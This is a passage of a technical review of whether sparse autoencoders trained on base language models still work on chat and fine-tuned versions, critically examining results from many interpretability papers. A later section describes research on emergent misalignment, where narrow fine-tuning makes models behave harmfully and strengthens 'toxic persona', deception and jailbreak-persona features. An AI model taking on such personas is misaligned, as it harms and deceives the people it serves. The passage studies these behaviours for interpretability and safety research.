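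This failure is serious for anyone who inserts a frozen SAE at every position, but it is easy to work around. Researchers interested in ordinary words can skip the affected positions, and Kissane and colleagues found that briefly retraining on chat activations fixed the problem. Later SAE collections largely avoid it by design. Lieberum and colleagues excluded the start and end markers from training. When they trained SAEs on a chat model, they also excluded the tokens that open the user's turn, because those have much larger norms. Good transfer results from such SAEs are therefore not evidence about these positions.

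### The failure in Gemma v1 2B

The Gemma v1 2B SAEs failed to transfer on ordinary tokens too. At layer 9, the base SAE raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, not far below the 12.45 that zeroing the residual stream produces. Its explained variance was −1,499%, so its squared error was about 16 times that of always guessing the mean activation. The chat SAE did even worse in the base model, where it activated 6,928 of its 32,768 features on an average token and raised the loss to 98.30, several times the loss of uniform guessing.

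Each SAE worked on the model it was trained on, where it explained between 77% and 80% of the variance. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to the weights, which differ far more between the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 2B than they do in other fine-tuned models. Lieberum made that comparison and shared it with them. The explanation is plausible, but three pairs of models are too few to show how much the weights can differ before an SAE trained on one model fails on the other.

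A difference in activation size alone probably does not explain the failure. If the chat model's activations were simply larger, the base SAE would activate too many features on the chat model. It did, with 219 active per token compared with 60 for the chat SAE. But the chat SAE would also activate too few features on the base model, and it activated thousands.

### Models fine-tuned for code and mathematics

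Other researchers ran a similar test on models fine-tuned for narrower purposes. They applied existing SAEs from layer 8 of Mistral-7B to a version fine-tuned on mathematics problems (MetaMath), and from layer 6 of Gemma v1 2B to a version fine-tuned on Python code. They did not train new SAEs on the fine-tuned models, so they could only compare each SAE's performance with its performance on its own base model.

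| Model | L0 | Loss increase | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 83 | 0.15 | 68% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 90 | 0.16 | 58% |
| Gemma v1 2B base | 54 | 0.51 | 97% |
| Gemma v1 2B, Python | 85 | 4.21 | −1,027% |

The results for Mistral follow the same pattern as with the chat model, with almost no extra loss and about ten percentage points less explained variance. Transfer fails again for Gemma, but this can't be attributed to the Python training, because the Python model started from Gemma's instruction-tuned version, to which the base SAE already did not transfer.

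The researchers also sampled 1,000 features, each active on between one token in 100,000 and one in ten, and correlated each feature's activations in the base model with its activations in the fine-tuned model on the same tokens. For Mistral the mean correlation was 0.958, so most features behaved much the same in both models despite a ten-point loss in explained variance. For Gemma the mean was 0.39, although about a tenth of the sampled features still correlated above 0.8. The researchers caution that this last result could be noise. If it is real, some of an SAE's features remain usable even after its reconstruction has collapsed.

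The similarity between raw activations before and after fine-tuning was a good indicator of which SAE would fail. The average cosine similarity was 0.965 in Mistral and 0.669 in Gemma. This check takes little compute because it needs no SAE, but two models are too few to establish a threshold. The test text came from the SAEs' original training data and not from mathematics or code, so the Mistral results may understate how much the features change on the material the model was fine-tuned for.

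*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested Gemma Scope SAEs, trained only on a base model, on code. One feature was active mainly on incorrect programs. Used as an error detector, it had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.821 in the base model and 0.772 in the chat model. The paper presents this as evidence that the mechanism persisted. But the base model solved only 29.9% of the benchmark's problems and the chat model 38.4%. If the test programs had the same mix of right and wrong answers, a detector that labelled every program incorrect would have scored about 0.82 and 0.76. The F1 scores are therefore very weak evidence about whether the feature survived.

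The paper's steering results are better evidence. Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. With the same feature and strength, the correction rate was 4.04% in the base model and 2.93% in the chat model, and both effects were statistically significant. The feature still had an effect after chat training, though it was small in both models. Some of the decline may be due to the test itself, because the chat model solved more problems unaided and its remaining errors may have been harder to fix.

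### Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B

The failure in Gemma v1 2B did not recur in Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layers 9, 20 and 31 and compared them with the base model's SAEs. They tested both on 1,024 of the chat model's answers to prompts from the fine-tuning data for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, another Google model. The base SAEs raised loss almost as little as the chat SAEs did. The gap in fraction of variance unexplained was larger, as it had been in Mistral.

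Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the two measures differ because fine-tuning mostly "re-weights" old features and also adds some new, chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. An SAE can still reconstruct re-weighted features well. If a feature becomes twice as strong, the encoder gives it a higher activation and the decoder adds twice as much of the same direction. But almost all the variance of a new direction outside the dictionary goes into the reconstruction error. If the new directions hold 8% of the variance, the fraction unexplained rises by about eight percentage points, but loss rises only to the extent that later layers use those directions to predict the next token.

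This hypothesis also fits Mistral, where explained variance fell by about eight points relative to the chat SAE and loss barely moved. But it remains speculation, as Lieberum and colleagues say. Reconstruction error would also rise if many old directions had each turned slightly, with no new features, and we can't tell the two apart from total error. They did rule out a uniform difference in activation size as the cause. When they rescaled the chat model's activations to the same average size as the base model's, the SAEs used fewer features, but the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy became very slightly worse.

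Lieberum and colleagues trained their chat SAEs on ordinary pretraining documents, with conversation markers added at the start and end. As with Mistral, SAEs trained on real conversations might have outperformed the base SAEs by a wider margin.

Other researchers have since relied on these results fairly broadly. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applies base-model SAEs to all 42 layers of the Gemma 2 9B chat model, citing Kissane et al. and Lieberum et al. as justification. But the comparison with chat-trained SAEs covers only three layers, the deepest being layer 31. It doesn't directly support using base-model SAEs on the last ten layers, where fine-tuning usually changes a model most.

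He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained SAEs of two sizes on the residual stream at each of the 32 layers of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, then ran them in the chat version on about 4,000 real conversations from the WildChat dataset. Except at the last layer, they found no significant increase in loss or in the number of active features. The result for active features is informative because they had replaced the fixed number in their TopK SAEs with a threshold, so the number could have risen.

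At layer 15, the larger SAE raised loss by 0.162 in the base model and by only 0.090 in the chat model. The base model was tested on ordinary text and the chat model on conversations, so the smaller increase doesn't show that the SAE suits the chat model better. He et al. make the same point, and suggest that predictions on conversations are more robust to the SAE's errors.

They also did not train an SAE on the chat model. A collapse like the one in Gemma v1 2B would have raised loss sharply, so their test can rule that out. But it can't show whether the SAE explained several points less variance than a chat-trained one would have, because in Mistral a gap of that size barely changed loss.

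### The last layer

The exception in Llama was layer 31, the last point in the residual stream before the model's final normalisation and output. He and colleagues did not investigate it further. Without a chat-trained SAE at that layer, we cannot tell whether the base SAE lacked directions that the chat model uses or whether any SAE would have performed poorly on conversations there.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, made the missing comparison, but in a different kind of model, the diffusion language model Dream-7B. It starts with masked positions and fills them in over repeated steps, using the text on both sides, instead of writing from left to right. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on the base model and on its supervised fine-tuned version, at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27. They then inserted both sets into the fine-tuned model.

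From layer 1 to layer 23, the two SAEs performed almost identically, both on ordinary text with masked words and on the model's answers to instructions. At layer 27, the deepest, the base SAE raised loss much more than the SAE trained on the fine-tuned model, especially on the answers. The fine-tuned model's SAE worked well at that layer on the same text, so the layer's difficulty cannot explain the base SAE's failure. Wang and colleagues conclude that the base SAE lacks directions that the model needs to follow instructions. They tested no layer between 23 and 27, so the failure could begin at any layer from 24 to 27.

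The close agreement in the earlier layers is somewhat less impressive than it looks. In the first few layers of Dream, inserting an SAE can lower the loss below its normal value, so loss is a doubtful measure of fidelity there. Wang and colleagues also compute explained variance by dividing the error by the total squared length of the activations, whereas Lieberum and colleagues divide by the variance around the mean. Dividing by squared length makes differences between SAEs look smaller whenever the mean is large. If the mean accounts for half of the squared length, two SAEs that miss 30% and 38% of the variance would score 85% and 81% instead of 70% and 62%.

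A result from the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B agrees with the Llama and Dream results, but its controls are weaker. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied an SAE trained on the base model to 549 cases in which the chat model had refused or answered wrongly. The SAE explained 50% of the variance in an average case, and the cosine between the original and reconstructed activations was 0.72. The paper calls the transfer marginal. It reports no score for the same SAE on the base model, so some of the error may be unrelated to fine-tuning.

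An earlier check in the same project had given much better figures, 82% and 0.90, but it used activations from four layers too early. An SAE can therefore score well on activations from the wrong layer, so a high reconstruction score is not enough to show that the transfer is set up correctly. The SAE was still useful at the right layer despite its low score. When the researchers intervened on selected features, the model's behaviour flipped in all 30 cases. A few features can evidently keep their causal effect even when the SAE as a whole fails to capture half the variance.

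### Larger models

These transfer tests all used models with nine billion parameters or fewer, and none isolates the effect of training a model to reason at length. Google DeepMind (2025) has since released Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025), which provides the tools for a larger-scale test on the Gemma 3 family. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

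According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind fine-tuned a version of every base-model SAE for the chat model this time, instead of relying on transfer. With both SAEs available at every layer, researchers can repeat Kissane and colleagues' comparison on a model three times the size of Gemma 2 9B, including in the last layers, where transfer failed in the smaller models.

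## Existing features that become active in new places: six base and chat pairs

Kissane and colleagues argued that base SAEs transfer to chat models because the two models' activations are similar. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that fine-tuning works mostly through feature drift, so that new behaviour comes from recombining concepts the base model already had.

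They tested this on six pairs of base and chat models: Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 at 3B and 7B. For each base model, they trained TopK SAEs at three layers, roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through. Each SAE had 65,536 features, with 100 active per token, and was trained on two billion tokens of SlimPajama, a public pretraining dataset. None of the layers is in the last tenth of its network, so the results do not cover the depth at which frozen SAEs failed in Llama and Dream.

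### The cost of new text and the cost of new weights

Running a base SAE on a chat model's conversations changes both the text and the model's weights. Galichin and colleagues changed them one at a time, using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of real chatbot conversations.

| Model | Text | Reported change in FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Base | SlimPajama | (starting point) |
| Base | Conversations | about 5% higher |
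| Chat | Conversations | another 2–3% higher |

The new text therefore worsened reconstruction about twice as much as the new weights did. This matters when interpreting a transfer test, because the effect of the new text has nothing to do with fine-tuning. The SAE saw no conversations in training, and it reconstructs them less well even in the model it was trained on.

It is unclear from the paper whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. From a starting FVU of 0.20, which is within the plotted range, increases of 5 and 2.5 points would give 0.275, while relative increases of 5% and 2.5% would give only about 0.215. The reported total of 7–8% fits both readings. Percentage points seem more likely, because the total would then be close to the eight points by which Mistral's base SAE trailed its chat SAE. If the changes are relative, transfer is much better than earlier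 work suggested. The ratio of the two increases is about the same either way.

That ratio may depend on the order of the steps. Galichin and colleagues changed the text first and did not test the chat model on SlimPajama, so they measured the effect of the new weights only on conversations. In Mistral, the base SAE did about seven points worse on the chat model than on the base model, with the same web text. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and SAEs differ, but the 2–3% degradation may not hold for other text.

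The researchers also trained SAEs on the chat models, using conversations, and the base SAEs did about 9% worse than these. The chat SAEs had only 0.5 billion training tokens, a quarter as many as the base SAEs. With equal training, the gap would probably have been wider.

Qwen2.5 was an exception, with little loss in any condition. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. That would explain why the chat weights caused little loss, since chat training would have had less to change. It explains less well why new text also caused little loss, because Qwen's SAEs, like the others, were trained only on SlimPajama.

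### Tokens on which the two models diverge

If transfer worked only because the base and chat activations were similar, a base SAE should do badly on tokens where they differed. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran each base model and its chat version on the same 10 million tokens of SlimPajama and rescaled the activations to correct for differences in size. They then kept the tokens where the cosine similarity between the two activations was below 0.9. In the median model, these made up 13.0% of tokens at the early layer, 17.1% at the middle layer and 12.7% at the late layer.

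On these tokens they computed two ratios. The explained ratio compares the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the chat and base activations:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}},\,\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{chat}})}{\text{MSE}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}},\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{base}})} .$$

A value below 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The intersection ratio is the Jaccard overlap between the features active in the two models on the same token.

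Across models and layers, the explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and the intersection ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, an intersection ratio of 0.1 means they share about 18, and 0.5 means they share about 67.

Galichin and colleagues conclude that the chat model is using other features from the base SAE's dictionary. They acknowledge that a low intersection ratio could instead mean that the SAE represents the chat activations poorly, but they had already found that base SAEs reconstruct chat activations nearly as well as base activations.

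The explained ratio is evidence against the simplest alternative, that everything fine-tuning added to an activation lies in directions the SAE cannot represent. If that were true, the SAE's error would be at least as large as the whole difference between the two models, and the ratio would be about 1 or more. A ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 means the SAE captured a substantial part of the difference. Up to roughly 30% to 70% of the difference could still lie outside what the SAE can represent, although some of the error must come from parts of the activation that did not change.

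The choice of tokens also lowers the explained ratio. For two activations of equal length with cosine $c$, the squared distance between them is $2(1-c)$ times their squared length. The factor $2(1-c)$ is 0.2 at a cosine of 0.9 and 0.8 at a cosine of 0.6. If the SAE misses 10% of the squared length in both cases, the explained ratio is 0.5 in the first and 0.125 in the second. The SAE does equally well on both tokens, and the ratio falls only because the models differ more on the second.

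The reconstruction quality that the argument relies on is also averaged over all tokens in conversations, whereas the intersection ratio comes from selected tokens in web text. For those selected tokens, the explained ratio is the only evidence of good reconstruction. The researchers do not report overlap for the other 83% to 87% of tokens, so we can't tell how much the active features change on a typical token.

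### How stable the active features are without fine-tuning

A low overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much the active features change when the model stays the same. Galichin and colleagues did not include a control for this, such as measuring overlap after moving the base activations in random directions by the same distance that fine-tuning moved them. Studies of unchanged models give a rough idea of how much change to expect.

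Numerical noise is too small to explain the result. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, rounded activations from GPT-2 to 16 bits, ran them through a frozen TopK SAE, and correlated each feature's activations before and after. The mean correlation was 0.99997, and every feature's correlation was above 0.9. Running the whole model at a coarser 16-bit precision still gave 0.998. But these correlations depend mostly on strong activations, so they could stay high even if many weak features became active or inactive.

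Larger changes do cause such turnover, and TopK SAEs are especially prone to it. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked which of a TopK SAE's active features stayed active, mainly in GPT-2. Of the features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. The last feature selected and the first one rejected were nearly tied in about 10% of examples at $k=32$ and in 54% at $k=128$. Dictionary size made little difference. Galichin and colleagues used $k=100$, so their active sets may well contain many features that a modest shift could replace.

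Changing the surrounding text can lower the overlap as much as the fine-tuning in this experiment did. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* reports Jaccard overlaps for 27 SAEs on eight models, measured at the end of a phrase before and after an edit elsewhere in the prompt, with no fine-tuning. The average overlap was 0.78 after replacing a word, 0.69 after adding punctuation, and 0.38 after either putting an irrelevant sentence in front or wrapping the prompt in a new format. These were ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, so the numbers are not a direct baseline for a TopK SAE, but they do show that overlaps of 0.1 to 0.5 are not unusual when activations differ noticeably for any reason.

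An intersection ratio near 0.5, on tokens chosen because the models diverge, is therefore weak evidence of systematic reallocation, since it could reflect many small replacements near the cutoff. A ratio near 0.1 is harder to explain that way, because more than 80 of the 100 active features would have to change, presumably including some of the strongest. Weighting the overlap by activation strength would help distinguish small replacements from systematic reallocation.

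### Refusal in Gemma 2 2B

In the refusal experiment, Galichin and colleagues studied particular features instead of overall turnover. Arditi et al. (2024) had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. The direction is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Galichin and colleagues computed it at layer 15 of the Gemma 2 2B chat model and asked how much of it they could rebuild from the base SAE's features.

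Using the same SAE for both models, they ranked every feature by how much more active it was on harmful than on harmless instructions, once in the chat model and once in the base model. From each ranking they took the top $k$ features and found the combination of their directions, with no negative weights, that came closest to the chat model's refusal direction. The squared cosine between the combination and the refusal direction is the share of the refusal direction's squared length that the combination accounts for.

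| Features used | Cosine, chosen in chat model | Share rebuilt | Cosine, chosen in base model | Share rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 9% | 0.12 | 1% |
| 16 | 0.37 | 14% | 0.27 | 7% |
| 32 | 0.44 | 19% | 0.31 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.51 | 26% | 0.34 | 12% |

Only 5 of the 64 features appeared in both lists. In causal tests on the chat model, the combination chosen from chat activations influenced refusal much more than the one chosen from base activations. Galichin and colleagues conclude that safety training made existing features respond to harmful instructions, although these features had responded to something else in the base model.

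The 26% share is far above chance, since 64 random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would account for less than 3% on average. Old features therefore carry part of the refusal direction, and the causal tests suggest that this part matters. The other 74% is unexplained and may be spread over lower-ranked features or lie in directions the base model did not have. The result also depends on the SAE's training text. Galichin and colleagues cite other researchers who found that base-model SAEs trained on chat data could approximate refusal directions.

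The comparison between the two lists favors the first, because both that list and the target direction come from the chat model's activations. A fairer comparison would also rebuild the base model's own harmful-minus-harmless direction from the features chosen in the base model.

The researchers also used different prompt formats, reading the chat model's features at the last token of its conversation template and the base model's at a line break after the plain instruction. Changing the format alone can replace many active features, so it probably explains some of the difference between the lists. Running the base model on the chat template, or the chat model on the plain format, would have separated the effect of the format from that of fine-tuning. The overlap of 5 in 64 is therefore weak evidence that the chat model's refusal features were inactive on the same instructions before chat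 training.

### Backtracking and misaligned personas

Experiments that avoid some of these problems also support reuse. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Without using an SAE, it compared the Llama 3.1 8B base model with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version fine-tuned to reason at length.

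They had the reasoning model write out solutions to 300 problems and used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked. They then ran both models on these texts and averaged each model's layer-10 activations from about 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began. They subtracted the model's average at comparable positions throughout the texts from each result, which gave one direction per model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so just over half of either direction's squared length lies along the other.

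Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations increased backtracking about as much as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction did not work simply by making words such as "wait" more likely, and its effect was clearly larger than that of several other additions, including random noise, which also had some effect. The result shows that the base model already represented something in the reasoning model's text that the reasoning model uses to determine when to backtrack. It does not show that the base model would produce this signal in its own writing, because the base model was run on text that the reasoning model had written.

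Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model, and they regard the direction as one part of the mechanism. The direction is present in a large share of activations, and backtracking can occur without it. This reuse also differs from feature drift defined by a feature's activity, because the direction exists in both models but triggers backtracking only through the reasoning model's later computation. A frozen SAE at layer 10 might show no change in such a feature even if the feature's role had changed completely.

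Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found feature reuse that fits the drift hypothesis more closely. Their model was also much larger than those in most SAE transfer tests. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated questions. The researchers trained an SAE on GPT-4o's pretraining data and applied it to the post-trained model before and after this fine-tuning. They ranked the SAE's 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose on 44 test prompts, then tested the top-ranked ones by adding or subtracting their directions.

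One of the features that rose most had activated most strongly, in pretraining documents, on quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its rise also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. When they mixed bad examples into good data, the feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when measured misalignment was still zero.

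The method could only find old features because it relied on a frozen SAE. Wang and colleagues expected the representations to stay similar because their fine-tuning was brief. They suggest that longer training may require crosscoders, which other researchers have used to look for chat-specific features. Their result shows that amplifying an old feature can be enough to change behaviour broadly, but not that fine-tuning usually works this way. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) have since found the same pattern in four open-weight models. Misalignment training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and jailbreak personas, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity.

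*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) includes the random controls that the drift experiments lack. Before any misalignment training, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and extracted the few directions in which its activations differed. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the extracted directions to the original model made it misaligned, but adding a random vector of the same length did not.

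This is good evidence that the later misalignment depends on directions the starting model already had, at least in this model. But blocking those directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention may have prevented broad misalignment partly by obstructing training. The starting model had also already been through instruction tuning, so the directions may have formed then rather than in pretraining.

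## Supervised fine-tuning followed step by step in Gemma 3 1B

Most of the comparisons so far measure a model only before and after fine-tuning. Chopra also measured during fine-tuning, using Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with 26 layers. Each of four fine-tuning runs started from a fresh copy of the model and updated all its weights. Three runs each used 2,000 examples from a different dataset: MultiNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), GSM8K (mathematics word problems) and WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests). The fourth used only 50 examples of tool calling, in which the model writes structured requests to outside software.

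After every 400 training examples, Chopra ran the model on the same held-out texts, 100 per task (13 for tool calling), and passed its activations through frozen SAEs at layers 7, 13 and 22. Since the texts and SAEs stayed the same, any change in the features came from changes in the model's weights.

The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the SAEs were the chat-model versions from *Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned these SAEs on the chat model's own answers to public user prompts.

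Freezing the SAE avoids a serious source of error. If researchers instead retrain it at each checkpoint, starting from the previous SAE, the features can move even when the model hasn't changed. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, data released with an anonymous paper, includes a test of this effect in which the SAE is retrained on an unchanged model. At layer 18, with JumpReLU SAEs, retraining alone accounted for 91 to 95% of the apparent drift.

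### Raw activations and sparse features

Chopra measured drift as a fall in cosine similarity, both for the raw activations and for the SAE's codes. These are the averages at the end of each run, using the largest dictionary, with 262,144 features:

| Task | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, features | Layer 13, raw | Layer 13, features | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.992 | 0.830 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
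| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.993 | 0.909 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.996 | 0.883 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.995 | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

In the paper's introduction, Chopra gives different feature cosines for MultiNLI (0.900, 0.847 and 0.509) without naming a dictionary size. They may come from one of the two smaller dictionaries, which have about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

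Much of the drift came early. At layer 22, the first 400 examples produced 59% of the eventual fall in the feature cosine on MultiNLI and 81% on WildJailbreak. Fifty tool-calling examples lowered it to 0.873. Training had no warm-up period of smaller updates, which may have made the early drift larger. The later decline was slower and not quite continuous. On GSM8K at layer 13, the feature cosine rose from 0.916 to 0.920 between 1,200 and 1,600 examples.

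The raw cosine was a poor measure of how much the features had changed. At layer 22, it was slightly lower after fine-tuning on tool calling than after fine-tuning on WildJailbreak, but the feature cosine was much higher.

### Why the two cosines differ

Chopra concludes that the stable raw activations mask substantial semantic drift. Ordinary geometry could produce much of the same gap. A cosine of 0.96 sounds like near identity, but it is what one gets after adding to a vector a perpendicular change 29% as long as the vector itself:

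$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.29^2}} \approx 0.96 .$$

The change is larger still in relation to what distinguishes one token from another. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a component shared by all tokens holds 80% of an activation's squared length, and that fine-tuning changes only the rest. If the total squared length is 1, the rest has 0.20 and the change has about 0.085. The cosine within the rest is then

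$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20}{0.20+0.085}} \approx 0.84 .$$

The SAE's codes largely leave out a shared component, because the decoder's constant bias can supply it. In Gemma Scope 2 the bias probably has to supply most of it, because McDougall and colleagues penalised features that were active too often. They report that they could eliminate all features active on more than 10% of tokens.

Thresholds widen the gap further, because a small change in a score can switch a feature on or off. For example, three features with a threshold of 5 might have scores of (10, 5.2, 4.8) before fine-tuning and (10, 4.8, 5.2) after. The cosine between the two sets of scores is 0.999. Setting the scores below 5 to zero gives the codes (10, 5.2, 0) and (10, 0, 5.2), whose cosine is 0.79.

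The size of the shared component in Gemma 3 1B is uncertain. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten other models. For Gemma Scope 2, they report that the fraction of variance unexplained is about 2.1 times as high outside this direction as overall, which by their formula means the direction holds about half the variance. However, a direction can hold most of the variance because of a few tokens with huge activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 97% to 3% when they left out the first token of each text. A large share is therefore only indirect evidence of a component shared by all tokens.

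The shared component could explain the MultiNLI results without any threshold effects only if it held 96 to 97% of the squared length at each of the three layers. Two unrelated tokens in the starting model would then have a raw cosine of about 0.96, so a cosine that high between the same token before and after fine-tuning would mean very little. Chopra does not report the cosine between unrelated tokens, which would take almost no compute to check. The shared component is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same calculation for tool calling at layer 22 gives only 84%. Thresholds and the direction of the change probably matter as well.

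The drift in the features is still real. Unlike the Jaccard overlaps that Galichin and colleagues measured on divergent tokens, the cosine weights each feature by the square of its strength, so turnover among very weak features has little effect on it. If the surviving features kept their strength and the code kept its length, a cosine of 0.557 would mean that other features had replaced those holding 44% of the code's squared length. The same value could also occur if every feature stayed active but their relative strengths changed a lot.

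### Switching features on and off

To find out which features fine-tuning disturbs, Chopra subtracted the starting model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same tokens, then removed the average change. Chopra then used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the remaining changes varied most, and kept enough directions to cover 90% of the variance, up to 50.

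At layer 7, the leading direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the change, depending on the task. At layer 22, it accounted for only 17% to 33%.

The next step was to move 500 of the starting model's activations along each direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ by one standard deviation of the change,

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{N}}\,\mathbf{v}_i ,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the singular value and $N$ the number of tokens. Chopra counted how many features switched on or off, and flagged as outliers the directions whose count was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. For each outlier, a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, sorted the ten features that switched most often into seven kinds, using published descriptions of the features.

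With the largest dictionary, the numbers of features of each kind were:

| Task | Layer | Code | Structure | Reasoning | Persona | Safety | Multilingual | Unrelated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| GSM8K | 22 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| MultiNLI | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| MultiNLI | 22 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
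| Tool calling | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Tool calling | 22 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 50 |
| WildJailbreak | 7 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| WildJailbreak | 22 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

"Structure" covers formatting such as bullet points and JSON, and "persona" covers greetings, apologies and other conversational habits.

Every outlier direction contributes exactly ten features, so the totals for safety training, 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, do not measure how many features switched. They therefore do not support Chopra's inference that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mostly affects early layers.

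The three outlier directions for safety at layer 7 are probably an artefact as well. The first direction covered 89.3% of the variance, and the analysis stopped adding directions once they covered 90%, so it may have kept only three. Among three values, none can be more than about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so none could pass the 1.5 cutoff. When no direction passed, the procedure took the five with the most switches, which here would mean all three. The feature cosines also contradict the claim, since safety training changed layer 7 about as much as GSM8K training did and changed layer 22 much more.

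Chopra also concludes that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to the task, such as code features in a model learning arithmetic. That may well be true, but the table is weak evidence for it. Five of the eight rows contain only ten features each, and Chopra does not report how common each kind of feature is in the whole dictionary. If a quarter of all features at layer 22 concern code, a random selection of 20 would contain five on average. "Unrelated" was also the default label when a description fitted no assistant capability. The share of features with this label depended on the dictionary. For tool calling at layer 22, it fell from 42.5% with the smallest dictionary to 12% with the largest.

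The probe has two further weaknesses. Singular value decomposition does not determine the sign of a direction, so $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $-\mathbf{v}_i$ are equally valid, but Chopra added only one of them. The opposite shift would switch a different set of features. Removing the average change also removes any shift that fine-tuning applied to every token. That shift could be important, because *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves a bias in activations even on random text.

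A few tokens with very large activations could also explain why one direction dominates at layer 7. No text comes before the opening marker, so its activation depends only on the weights, and fine-tuning moves it by the same amount in every text. If that movement is large, it will appear as a single strong direction even if ordinary tokens hardly moved that way. Chopra does not mention excluding such tokens.

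Part of the change from fine-tuning ran along directions that the SAE already had. In the probe, at least ten dictionary features for each task and layer had a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 with a main direction of change. By comparison, the closest of 262,144 random directions in 1,152 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15.

But those ten features cannot all represent separate concepts. At most four perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.5 with the same vector, so several of the ten must overlap. Delisle and Tan describe SAEs that rebuild one dominant direction from several features partly aligned with it. These features seldom recurred when they retrained the SAE from a different seed. If SAEs do the same with the main directions of change in Gemma 3 1B, we may learn little about what fine-tuning did from the descriptions of the matching features.

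### Concentration in a hundred features

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*SAE as a Crystal Ball*, 2026) measured how concentrated the change was across features instead of across directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions and compared the result with the starting model, using one SAE with 28,672 features at layer 25. The 100 features that changed most, or 0.35% of the dictionary, accounted for 25% of the total change. The change was more evenly spread over the activation's raw coordinates.

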